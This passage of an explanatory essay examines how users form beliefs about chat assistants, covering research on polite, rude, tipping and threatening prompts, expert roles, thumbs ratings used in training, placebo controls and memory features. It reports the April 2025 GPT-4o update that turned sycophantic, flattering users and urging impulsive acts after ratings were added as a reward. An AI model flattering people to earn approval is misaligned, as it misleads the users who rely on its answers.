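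Few people write 80 custom instructions, so tests of coding agents may be more relevant. These assistants write and edit software, often under standing rules from the user. In *Harness-IF* (2026), 12 builds of such agents followed 76.0 percent of commands, which required or forbade something, and 90.6 percent of preferences. The paper suggests that the agents followed preferences more often because the preferences often matched what they would have done anyway.

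This makes a high rate of compliance misleading. A user who writes "I prefer clear explanations" will probably get them, but might have gotten them anyway. The instruction could have no effect even if nearly every reply satisfies it. When the assistant follows an unusual command, such as ending every reply with a question, that is much better evidence that the instruction changed its behavior, because it would rarely do so unprompted.

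Such tests measure how often models follow instructions, but not whether users notice when they don't, and there is little direct evidence on that. Users presumably notice a reply in the wrong language. They are less likely to notice when a model doesn't follow "tell me when you are unsure", because a reply that mentions no doubts looks the same either way.

### How a phrase could improve an answer

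Politeness, tips, threats, expert roles and "take a deep breath" add no information about the problem. They could still affect the answer, because a model learns which kinds of text tend to occur together. An expert role makes technical vocabulary more likely. A courteous question may resemble questions that received careful answers in the training data, and a request that promises a tip may resemble requests that received long answers. Such effects wouldn't require the model to want money or fear punishment. They also wouldn't guarantee accuracy, since text that sounds expert can be wrong.

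*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that the literal meaning of a phrase may matter little. After the researchers edited a model's training data, the prompt "Think duck duck goose" worked about as well as "Think step by step". The phrase helped because the model had learned to associate it with worked solutions. "Take a deep breath" often comes with a request to work step by step, and any benefit might come from the same kind of association.

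"Think step by step" has a better record than most popular phrases, but it helps much less now. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Five ways of asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points in models that the researchers had not otherwise asked to reason. In models that already reasoned before answering, they changed accuracy by about half a point at most. Turning on built-in reasoning added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.

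Advice can therefore go out of date without users noticing. Someone who learned the phrase in 2023 and still uses it will get better answers than they did then, but mostly because the models have improved. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports that prompting techniques have also become less effective for programming tasks. With GPT-4o, requests for step-by-step reasoning and worked examples improved results slightly or made them worse. Techniques that added new information to the prompt still helped somewhat.

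### Politeness, tips and threats

Researchers at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs have tested several popular rules in a series called Prompting Science. In the first report, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times with each wording. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

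On individual questions, switching between "please" and "I order you" changed the success rate by up to 60 percentage points. Each phrasing did better on some questions, and the differences balanced out over the whole set.

The third report covered tips and threats. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared a plain prompt with eight alternatives:

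- a tip of $1,000 or of a trillion dollars;
- a threat to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy;
- a statement that the answer was very important to the user's career;
- an email saying that the model would be shut down if it failed;
- a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment.

They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini on the 198 GPQA questions and on 100 engineering questions from another difficult set, MMLU-Pro. Each model answered each question 25 times with each prompt.

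No tip or threat brought a meaningful improvement overall. The researchers compared eight alternatives with the plain prompt in five models, making 40 comparisons for each set of questions. They found five statistically significant differences on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about two in each set, so some effects were probably real, but they followed no general rule. The shutdown email sharply reduced the scores of both Gemini models on the engineering questions because they responded to the email instead of answering. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on those questions by nearly 10 points, the only notable improvement in the study.

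Results for single questions varied much more, from a gain of 36 percentage points to a loss of 35. Chance could explain part of this. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time and answers it 25 times with each of two equally good prompts. The two success rates will differ by at least 36 points in about one comparison out of 65. Among 198 such questions, about three would have gaps that large. The 60-point differences in the politeness test are much harder to explain by chance, because each success rate came from 100 attempts.

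Because of such differences, even careful people can keep believing a false rule. Suppose a phrase raises the success rate by 30 points on half of all questions and lowers it by 30 points on the other half. Its average effect is zero. A user who tests it on a question where it helps could repeat the test 100 times and get a convincing result every time. Applying that result to other questions would be a mistake, and to discover it the user would need to test many different questions instead of repeating the first one.

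Social media could make the rule look even stronger, because people have more reason to post about a phrase that worked for them than about one that made no difference. Two users with opposite rules could also both be right about the questions they tried.

### Does rudeness work?

A small study suggested that rude prompts can improve accuracy. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. The very polite versions began with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" One very rude version began, "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Average accuracy over ten runs rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8 to 84.8 percent.

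On a test of 50 questions, those four percentage points equal two correct answers. The difference was statistically significant, but the calculation treated the ten runs as the sample. It therefore showed that the gap would probably reappear on the same 50 questions, not that rudeness helps in general. If an insult fixed two answers and spoiled none, that would be weak evidence about other questions, because two coin tosses also land the same way half the time. ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answer key. Dobariya and Kumar called their experiments preliminary.

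United Nations University's *The Politeness Paradox* still turned the result into advice, recommending that readers cut "please" from their prompts. Its subtitle was "Why Being Rude to AI Unlocks Shockingly Better Results", and it called the effect "real and replicable" within the study's scope. It also mentioned that the gain amounted to about two questions and told readers not to insult their assistants.

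In February 2026, the same researchers repeated the test and added 570 questions on 57 subjects from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. They published the results in a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026). The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy.

| Tone | 50 questions, 2025 | 50 questions, 2026 | 570 questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% | 81.0% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% |
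| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% | 81.3% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% |

The advantage of very rude over very polite prompts shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4 on the 50 questions and to 0.2 on the larger set. Neutral prompts scored lower on average in 2026 than in any of the ten original runs, so something besides tone had apparently changed. Consistent results from runs made close together may not predict how the service will behave months later.

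Other models reacted differently to the 570 questions. GPT-5 nano scored 82.4 percent with neutral prompts and 71.2 percent with threats. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher with threats, at 90.7 percent compared with 89.4. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite dropped from 70.9 to 60.5 percent with flattering prompts.

Even the large drops depended on the setup. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) later tested the same four models, again on 570 MMLU questions, but asked them to show their reasoning and worded the tones differently. GPT-5 nano now scored 86.9 percent with threats and 86.4 percent with neutral prompts, so its earlier 11-point drop was not a fixed response to threats.

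Tone affected the length of the replies much more than their accuracy. Average length differed by 13 to 44 percent between the tones with the longest and shortest replies, depending on the model. GPT-4o used about 291 tokens after flattery and 223 after a rude command, with almost the same accuracy (88.6 and 89.0 percent). The rude command also told the model not to "give any extra text", so rudeness may not have caused the shorter replies. A user could easily attribute a shorter reply to the insult when the request for brevity caused it.

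Another study, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), found that rudeness tended to lower accuracy. It made 36 comparisons between very rude prompts and neutral or very polite ones, using GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Accuracy was lower with the very rude prompts in 27 of them, though the effects were generally small and Gemini's accuracy was fairly stable.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested eight more recent ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models scored how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. The researchers used five levels of politeness, with three wordings for each, and compared the scores with human judgments.

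Tone made little difference to most models. The main exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which agreed more with the human judges when the prompt was very rude or extremely deferential. With a neutral prompt it scored passages too generously, and both extremes made it stricter. Zhang and Li concluded that tone was probably changing the model's strictness more than its judgment. If the human judges had been more lenient, the same change could have reduced agreement.

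This could mislead someone who asks for feedback on an essay. If an insult makes the assistant more critical, its feedback may seem more perceptive when it is only applying a harsher standard. More reasoning doesn't necessarily improve judgment. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 120 percent more reasoning tokens after rude prompts than after neutral ones, yet it agreed with people least after the rude ones.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also offers indirect evidence about tips. It tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in tasks such as bargaining. Statements like "you are graded on accuracy" appeared to have no effect on manipulation unless the task itself contained a reward or penalty. The study did not measure whether answers were correct, but a promise of $1,000 is the same kind of statement, since nobody pays the model.

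Few people insult assistants. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations. The tone was blunt in 81.5 percent, polite in 5.6 percent and rude in 0.9 percent. Most of the rest were neutral.

### Expert roles

Guides from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage users to give the model an expert role, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. The article describes the fourth Prompting Science report, which tested roles in six models on nearly 200 PhD-level questions and 300 other difficult ones. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the role matched the subject. Asking the model to respond like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. When the expert role didn't match the subject, a model sometimes declined a question as outside its expertise, in some cases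 in more than 10 out of 25 attempts.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found no benefit from a more elaborate prompt in models that reason before answering. He gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt only asked the question, while another assigned the role of an instructor with a perfect score and set out a method for solving the problem. GPT-5 scored 98.8 percent with the simple prompt and 98.6 percent with the elaborate one. Such high scores leave little room for improvement, but the two weakest models, which scored around 60 percent, showed no significant benefit either.

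Roles do change open-ended answers. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the AI a role, such as cardiologist. They ran each task with and without the role, keeping the other instructions the same. Another language model rated the replies for expert depth and correctness, and a program checked whether they followed strict rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The table shows how the role changed the results for five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

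| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Following strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |

The role made answers deeper in most models, but it made all eight worse at following strict rules. A user who asks the assistant to act as a cardiologist may therefore be right that the answer changed, and even that it became deeper. If the same answer exceeds a word limit, they are less likely to connect that with the role. The role is also poor evidence that the facts are right, given the Wharton results on questions with known answers.

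### Where users get their rules

The Copilot study by Seymour and colleagues shows how such rules develop. Participants looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day trip, then explained their strategies. The study appeared in 2026, but the interviews are probably older, since four participants had used Google's chatbot when it was called Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024.

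They used conflicting strategies because they had different theories about Copilot. Some thought that a detailed prompt produces a detailed answer, so they described everything they could. Others thought that Copilot misses details in long prompts, so they split the task into several short ones. Some believed that it responds like a person and wrote to it as they would to one.

Besides trial and error, participants got ideas from friends and social media. One participant had repeatedly searched for prompts and had learned from posts online that "you got to tell them, assume you're an expert on XYZ". Nobody mentioned guidance from the company that made the assistant. Such guidance might not have corrected this rule, since the companies often recommend giving the assistant a role themselves.

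Participants' habit of blaming their own wording for failures can lead them to keep believing a rule despite evidence against it. For example, a user who credits the detail when a detailed prompt succeeds can decide, when one fails, that it wasn't detailed enough.

Participants also thought that rewording a question would change the answer. This is often true, which may have made them more convinced of their mistaken belief that repeating a question gets the same answer. A few, however, described Copilot's answers as something of a lottery.

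### What people can learn about prompting

People can learn some prompting techniques that work, such as stating the format they want, supplying facts that the model lacks and asking for reasoning from a model that doesn't already do it. In their image-generation experiment, Jahani and colleagues showed that people can also adapt to a particular model, but they warn that a prompt that works well with one version may fail with the next. It is less clear whether a short course can teach people to get better results.

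In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues tested this with 29 science journalists in Switzerland in April 2024. The journalists used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn the summary of a scientific article into a short social media post. They then took a two-hour course and wrote a post about a second article. One article was about psychiatric hospitalization and the other about gun violence, and half of the journalists started with each.

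The course changed how the journalists prompted ChatGPT. The share who gave it relevant context rose from 41 to 69 percent, and the share who refined their prompts in several steps rose from 55 to 72 percent. Their average rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 out of 7. Their rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.76, though this could be chance. In the discussion afterward, they complained about its style and its poor fit with Swiss culture.

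The posts themselves didn't clearly improve. Four experts scored them without knowing which came after the course, subtracting points for errors and adding points for depth. The average score rose from −1.31 to −0.69 for posts about hospitalization but fell from 0.13 to −0.62 for posts about gun violence. Both changes are described as non-significant in the paper's text but marked as significant in its table. Ratings from 285 ordinary readers were also mixed.

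One group of journalists wrote about gun violence before the course and hospitalization after it, while the other group did the reverse. The first group had the better average on both articles, by 0.62 points on hospitalization and 0.75 on gun violence. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the course may have suited one topic better than the other, but a simpler possibility is that the first group was better at the task, which would produce these scores even if the course had no effect. Averaging the before-to-after changes on the two topics cancels out any constant difference between the groups and gives an effect of about −0.07 points, or almost nothing.

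The study can't rule out a real benefit either, because it had few participants, only one post from each journalist before the course and one after, and no group that practiced without training. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 222 participants to reliably detect the smallest effect they saw in the experts' scores. The journalists had good reason to feel more expert, since they were using more of the techniques they had learned, but that feeling was weak evidence that their posts were better.

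## Ratings and settings whose effects users cannot see

A user who gets a dull recipe can type a complaint, which can change the next reply, or press the thumbs-down button, which usually only sends a record to the company. If the rating ever changes the assistant's behavior, it does so later and for all users.

### From a button to a new model

Meta has published a detailed account of how it turned reactions into training for its Meta AI chatbot. As Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, explain, users could press and hold a reply to add a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. A heart then took the following path:

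1. **Logging.** The product recorded which replies received a heart. Only about 0.1 percent did.
2. **Selection and pooling.** The researchers assembled 1 million examples from many users, each containing a reply and up to ten turns of conversation before it. They raised the share with hearts to 10 percent so that there would be enough to learn from. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had liked it and moved on.
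3. **Training a reward model.** A smaller language model learned to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart.
4. **Training the chatbot.** The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each practice prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training made replies like the best one more likely. Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The hearts had a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another.
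5. **Testing on users.** The company randomly assigned users to one of these two versions or to a baseline trained in the same way but with a weight of zero for hearts. Compared with the baseline, the rate of hearts was 9.7 percent higher with the lower weight and 28 percent higher with the higher one.

After the third step, no single heart had much effect, because each was one of about 100,000 positive examples and the reward model learned only a general pattern from them. The new chatbot applied that pattern to everyone, including people who had never given a heart. Even the 28 percent increase in the rate of hearts would have been hard for a user to notice. If the starting rate was close to the average, the increase was from 10 hearts per 10,000 replies to about 13.

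Hearts also changed the chatbot in ways users had not quite meant. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often gave a heart when ending a conversation warmly. The reward model also sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores, since few people give a heart to a refusal. A user who gave a heart to a useful restaurant tip may have contributed slightly to the chatbot's more affectionate goodbyes.

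Ratings other than hearts have this problem too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* summarizes research in which raters favored longer, more assertive and more agreeable replies, although they were supposed to be judging other qualities. A thumbs-up doesn't record which feature of the reply led the user to give it.

### Corrections and personal controls

A typed correction is easier to learn from than a thumbs-down. If the user writes "I don't eat fish" and the next recipe contains salmon, they know at once that the correction failed. One person interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) complained that an assistant had apologized and then repeated the same answer. A repeated answer is annoying, but the user can at least see that they need to try something else. A thumbs-down gives them no such information, because the next reply would have been the same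 without it.

Some controls act after a delay, but only for the person who uses them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may list personal sources that contributed to a reply, such as an old chat or a saved memory, and that users can sometimes mark a source as relevant or not relevant. They may also be able to select "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting it from its source.

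Marking an old chat about salmon as not relevant is meant to change how ChatGPT personalizes replies for that user, while a thumbs-down on a salmon recipe may be pooled with everyone else's ratings, although both look like ways of giving feedback. Even the effect of marking a chat is difficult to check. ChatGPT doesn't look through a user's history for every reply, so the old chat might not have come up again anyway, and OpenAI doesn't state how much weight one mark carries.

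### What a rating sends, and what opting out changes

People can usually stop a company from training on their conversations, but a rating can override that choice. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar exception for business customers of its assistant, Claude.

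| Account | Chats without a rating | Chats with a rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal, training allowed | OpenAI may train on them | OpenAI may train on the whole chat |
| ChatGPT, personal, opted out | OpenAI does not train on new chats | OpenAI may train on the whole chat |
| Claude, business | Anthropic does not train on them by default | Anthropic may train on the whole chat |

The most certain effect of the button is therefore to give the company permission to use the conversation. Suppose a user opts out of training for privacy, asks about a medical symptom, and gives a bad answer a thumbs-down. They may think they have only complained about the answer, but they have also allowed the company to train on everything they wrote about the symptom.

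When a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and does not combine it with the user's other chats. Claude therefore can't learn that user's tastes from the rating. OpenAI's wording is easier to misunderstand. On one page, OpenAI tells users that allowing training helps its models get "better at solving your specific problems". A reader could easily take this as a promise of personalization, but the page describes training models that many people share.

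*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback on them. Most did not indicate whether a rating would help train the model for everyone or adjust results for the person who gave it. When a form included an explanation, it usually appeared only after the user had clicked the thumbs icon, and in some cases after the product had already sent the vote.

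Some users try to infer from the rating buttons whether their conversations are used for training. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, someone who had disabled training asked whether seeing the thumbs icons meant it was still on. Another user who had disabled training also saw the icons. Users can't tell from the icons whether training is on, but pressing one can affect whether a conversation is used for it.

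### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, ratings contributed to a sudden change in ChatGPT that many users noticed. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

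OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models before, but this update added them as an extra reward signal, alongside changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favor agreeable replies, so their ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

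Ratings also helped the update pass its final checks. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as their thumbs ratings. This was a poor test for sycophancy, since a model trained to earn thumbs-ups would be likely to earn them. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

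On April 26, ChatGPT was flattering users, including people who had never rated anything, after an update that changed several parts of its training at once. A user who had given a compliment a thumbs-up in March might have taken the flattery as a sign that ChatGPT had learned what they liked. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update, so many users wouldn't have known that they were talking to a different model.

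OpenAI could in principle have measured the combined effect of the ratings through ablation, which means training the same model again without them and comparing the two. Measuring the effect of one person's thumbs-up would have required another training run without that single rating, and the difference would almost certainly have been too small to detect. In its own account, OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of the changes and says only that each "may have played a part".

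Users could have drawn another false conclusion from the end of the episode. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A user who had pressed thumbs-down on Saturday would have found a more restrained assistant by Tuesday, and could reasonably have thought that the button worked. The user's feedback may have had some influence, because OpenAI's staff were monitoring feedback that weekend. But it could only have contributed to their decision to withdraw the update, which they would almost certainly have made without it.

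### What users think their ratings do

Many early ChatGPT users rated replies without knowing what effect their ratings had. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 users, 76 percent of whom had used the thumbs buttons. The researchers asked the 152 people who had also sent written comments whether they agreed that OpenAI had addressed their reasons for commenting. Almost half (47 percent) neither agreed nor disagreed, which is understandable given how little they could see. Only 11 percent had received any follow-up from OpenAI. The researchers sought out people who had given feedback, so these figures don't describe ChatGPT users in general.

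In more recent interviews, Frik and colleagues, some of whom worked for eBay, tested a new feedback form with 13 eBay users. Some saw at once that ratings could help train a model, while others doubted that anyone would read their comments or fix the problems they reported. After trying the form, participants were more confident that the company would use their feedback, because the form seemed designed specifically for AI. They had seen only a mock-up, so their confidence was based on how the form looked, not on anything the company had done with a rating.

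Other people don't think of giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users of chat assistants, five of whom had little experience with complex tasks. These five tended to give up when a conversation went badly, and several hadn't known they could give feedback. The experienced users mostly reworded their requests instead. The paper also cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4 percent of which contained written feedback on a reply.

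Users of companion apps often have more elaborate theories. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analyzed 22,374 Reddit posts and comments about Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters. Users described several ways of "training" a character. Some edited its replies to be more like what they wanted and expected the next reply to need less editing. Others wrote long messages because they believed a character would reply in one sentence if they did. One recommended rating responses to "see if that helps at all". Another blamed a character's dominant behavior on other people, whose "craziest fantasies" had supposedly trained it.

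The study did not test these theories, which involve very different routes of influence. An edited reply or a long message becomes part of the context, so it can affect the next reply without any training. Users who rely on these methods may be right that they work but wrong about why, like the people who treated a thermostat as a valve. Other people's fantasies could reach a character only if the company trained on their chats or stored them where the character's model could read them. A rating would need a similar route. Calling all of this "training" makes it easy to assume that a rating works as quickly as an edit.

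Users who think an assistant is improving might also conclude that their ratings work. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants used a chatbot over several sessions and rated it as increasingly competent. The increase was about the same whether or not the chatbot was personalized to them. The study didn't examine thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but someone who pressed them throughout might have attributed the apparent improvement to their ratings.

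### YouTube's feedback buttons

Users can also make the opposite mistake and decide that a weak control does nothing. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) used a browser extension to record the YouTube recommendations of 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 people, who tended to feel that YouTube's feedback buttons didn't change their recommendations at all. "Eventually it always comes back," one participant said of unwanted videos.

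Mozilla tested this belief with the extension, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, an article about the study, explains that for some volunteers the button sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, such as "Dislike", while for a control group it was a placebo that sent nothing. Mozilla then counted bad recommendations, meaning videos similar to one the volunteer had rejected.

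| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The volunteers were nearly right. The buttons had some effect but didn't stop most unwanted videos. YouTube objected that the method ignored how its controls work. The objection is reasonable if a button is only meant to block one video or channel, since Mozilla counted all similar videos. It matters less for users who press the button hoping to see fewer similar videos.

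An individual could hardly have measured the weaker effects. If 20 percent of someone's recommendations would be unwanted without pressing any button, a button that prevented 11 percent of these would lower the share to 17.8 percent. To detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards, they would need to check about 5,000 recommendations with the button and another 5,000 without it. For the strongest button, which would lower the share to 11.4 percent, about 280 of each would be enough. Both figures assume that recommendations are independent. They aren't, so the real numbers would probably be higher.

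The effects of thumbs buttons in chat assistants should be even harder to judge than those of YouTube's buttons. YouTube's buttons applied to the recommendations of the person who pressed them, so users could watch for similar videos. A rating that is pooled with other users' ratings has no particular effect on the replies that person gets. But chat users can ask for fewer fish recipes in words, while YouTube users in the study had to guess which button would express what they meant.

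### A slider that did nothing

A control with no effect can still make people feel better, although the benefit may be small. In 2018, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave Twitter users a slider that was supposed to filter their feeds by popularity. Even when the slider only shuffled the posts, users were about one point more satisfied on a seven-point scale than without a slider. They easily found reasons why the posts matched the setting, even when the posts contradicted their expectations.

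Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested the idea again in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 762 American adults to one of five versions of a Twitter feed, which they browsed for 60 seconds. One version had a working popularity slider, and another had a fake one that showed random posts. Two had no slider, one with posts in chronological order and the other in random order. The fifth had a button that only swapped the first two threads.

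Satisfaction was similar in all five groups. The largest difference, between the group with the working slider and the group with a random feed and no slider, was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found little effect.

Fewer than a third of participants in the main experiment used the slider they were given. Among those who used the fake slider, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8 to 12 percent, though the data were also consistent with no effect. Just having a slider on the screen did not make people more satisfied, and neither did clicking the swap button. Hsu and colleagues concluded that the best explanation was that people who expected the slider to improve the feed used it and then judged the feed more favorably.

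They also suggest that the earlier effect was so much larger because the 2018 study showed only ten posts at a time, so even a fake slider was useful as a way to see more. In the newer study, people could scroll down instead.

The same confusion could easily arise in a chat. Suppose an assistant had a "creativity" setting that did nothing. A user who changed it after a bad reply and asked again would often get a better reply by chance, just as they would after a useless rewording. They could then mistakenly credit the setting for the improvement.

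The slider experiments don't show how people respond to thumbs buttons. The feed changed as soon as someone moved the slider, while a rating produces no visible change in the replies. Hsu and colleagues note that buttons with delayed effects, such as "See less like this", still need testing. Their participants also browsed for a minute with no particular goal. Someone who needs a correct answer may be less satisfied with a fake setting.

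### Comfort or deception

Defenders of placebo controls argue that some are harmless and make people feel better. Hsu and colleagues cite crosswalk buttons and elevator "close door" buttons that aren't connected to anything. Little depends on these buttons, and they give people a sense of control while they wait. People might approve of the deception in some cases. In a 2013 survey about medical placebos, 76 percent of respondents found a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21 percent thought placebos were never acceptable.

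Critics see a fake control as a lie that wastes people's effort and hides how little power they have. Mozilla's participants kept pressing buttons that prevented few unwanted videos. Engadget reported that some also watched while logged out or used a VPN to hide their location. A misleading control can also do direct harm. Facebook once let users restrict their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with outside apps that their friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. People who discover that a control is misleading may stop trusting controls that work.

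Hsu and colleagues think placebo controls are rarely ethical on social media, with possible exceptions such as ignoring a request for more diet videos from someone with an eating disorder. Their results also weaken the case for using placebo controls to comfort users, because a benefit of 0.13 points or less does little to justify deceiving them. In a chat assistant, users who relied on a fake setting would also miss the chance to type a correction that might have worked.

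A thumbs button doesn't change the reply that the user is unhappy with, but it isn't strictly a placebo control, because the company may use the rating. Whether it misleads people therefore depends largely on how the product describes it. Frik and colleagues recommend that feedback forms emphasize benefits to the user, such as "more customized recommendations", instead of vague improvements to the model. This could encourage more people to give feedback, but where ratings only go into a shared pool, it would promise a personal effect that the button doesn't have. They also recommend explaining how the company will use the feedback, but an honest explanation of pooled ratings would contradict that promise.

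## Memory: what is stored, when it is used and what users think

Unlike a pooled rating, an edit to memory applies only to the person who makes it and can affect their next conversation. This should make it easier for users to learn what memory does than what the thumbs buttons do. However, the same fact can be stored in several places, and the product controls when each one is used.

### Kinds of memory

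Current assistants can draw on four kinds of stored information about a user:

- notes that the user asks the assistant to save;
- notes that the assistant saves without a request, because the user mentioned something that could be useful later;
- summaries that the product infers from many past chats;
- files, email and other data from connected accounts.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024. The model wrote these short notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which goes through past chats and writes memories from them. In June 2026, it began rolling out a more capable version, with a summary page where users can read and correct the highlights. Some users can still switch back to the older list of notes.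 Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT may also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

### How ChatGPT writes, updates and uses a memory

Suppose a user types, "I'm vegetarian. What can I cook tonight?" In the older system, the model can answer the question and send a note, such as "User is vegetarian", to a storage tool named "bio". With dreaming, the model doesn't need to save a note during the chat. The background process may find the remark later and combine it with remarks from other chats, so the user may not be able to trace the memory to any single message.

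Saved notes often go out of date. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has come home from Singapore, asks for takeout that is still open, and gets a list of all-night restaurants in Singapore. The company designed the newer system to rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" when the trip ends. This can fix the problem without the user doing anything, but a user who had complained about the restaurants the day before could easily think the complaint fixed it.

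ChatGPT looks for memories only when they seem likely to help, so it will probably use a note about diet to answer a question about dinner but not a question about taxes. In less obvious cases, users have little basis for predicting which notes it will use.

ChatGPT then adds the selected information to the context. Memory can also affect a reply before the model starts to write it. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to improve its web search queries. A vegetarian who asks for a good restaurant could therefore get results from a search for vegetarian restaurants, and the reply might never mention their diet.

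### How Claude and Gemini differ

Claude saves memories as separate topics during chats, either on request or on its own. Users can read, edit and delete each topic (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). Searching past chats is a separate feature for paying users, and each search appears as a step in the conversation.

By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive information, such as details about health or religion. It shows a notice the first time it declines to save something for this reason. Health information presumably includes a nut allergy. A user who mentions one and forgets the notice might get a recipe with peanuts a month later and conclude that Claude's memory is broken, when a privacy setting had stopped Claude from saving the allergy.

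Gemini can draw on much more information from outside its chats. If users opt in to Personal Intelligence, Gemini can use their past chats and instructions, as well as data from Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Maps, Search and YouTube. Someone who has been watching barbecue videos might get different dinner suggestions without having told Gemini anything about food.

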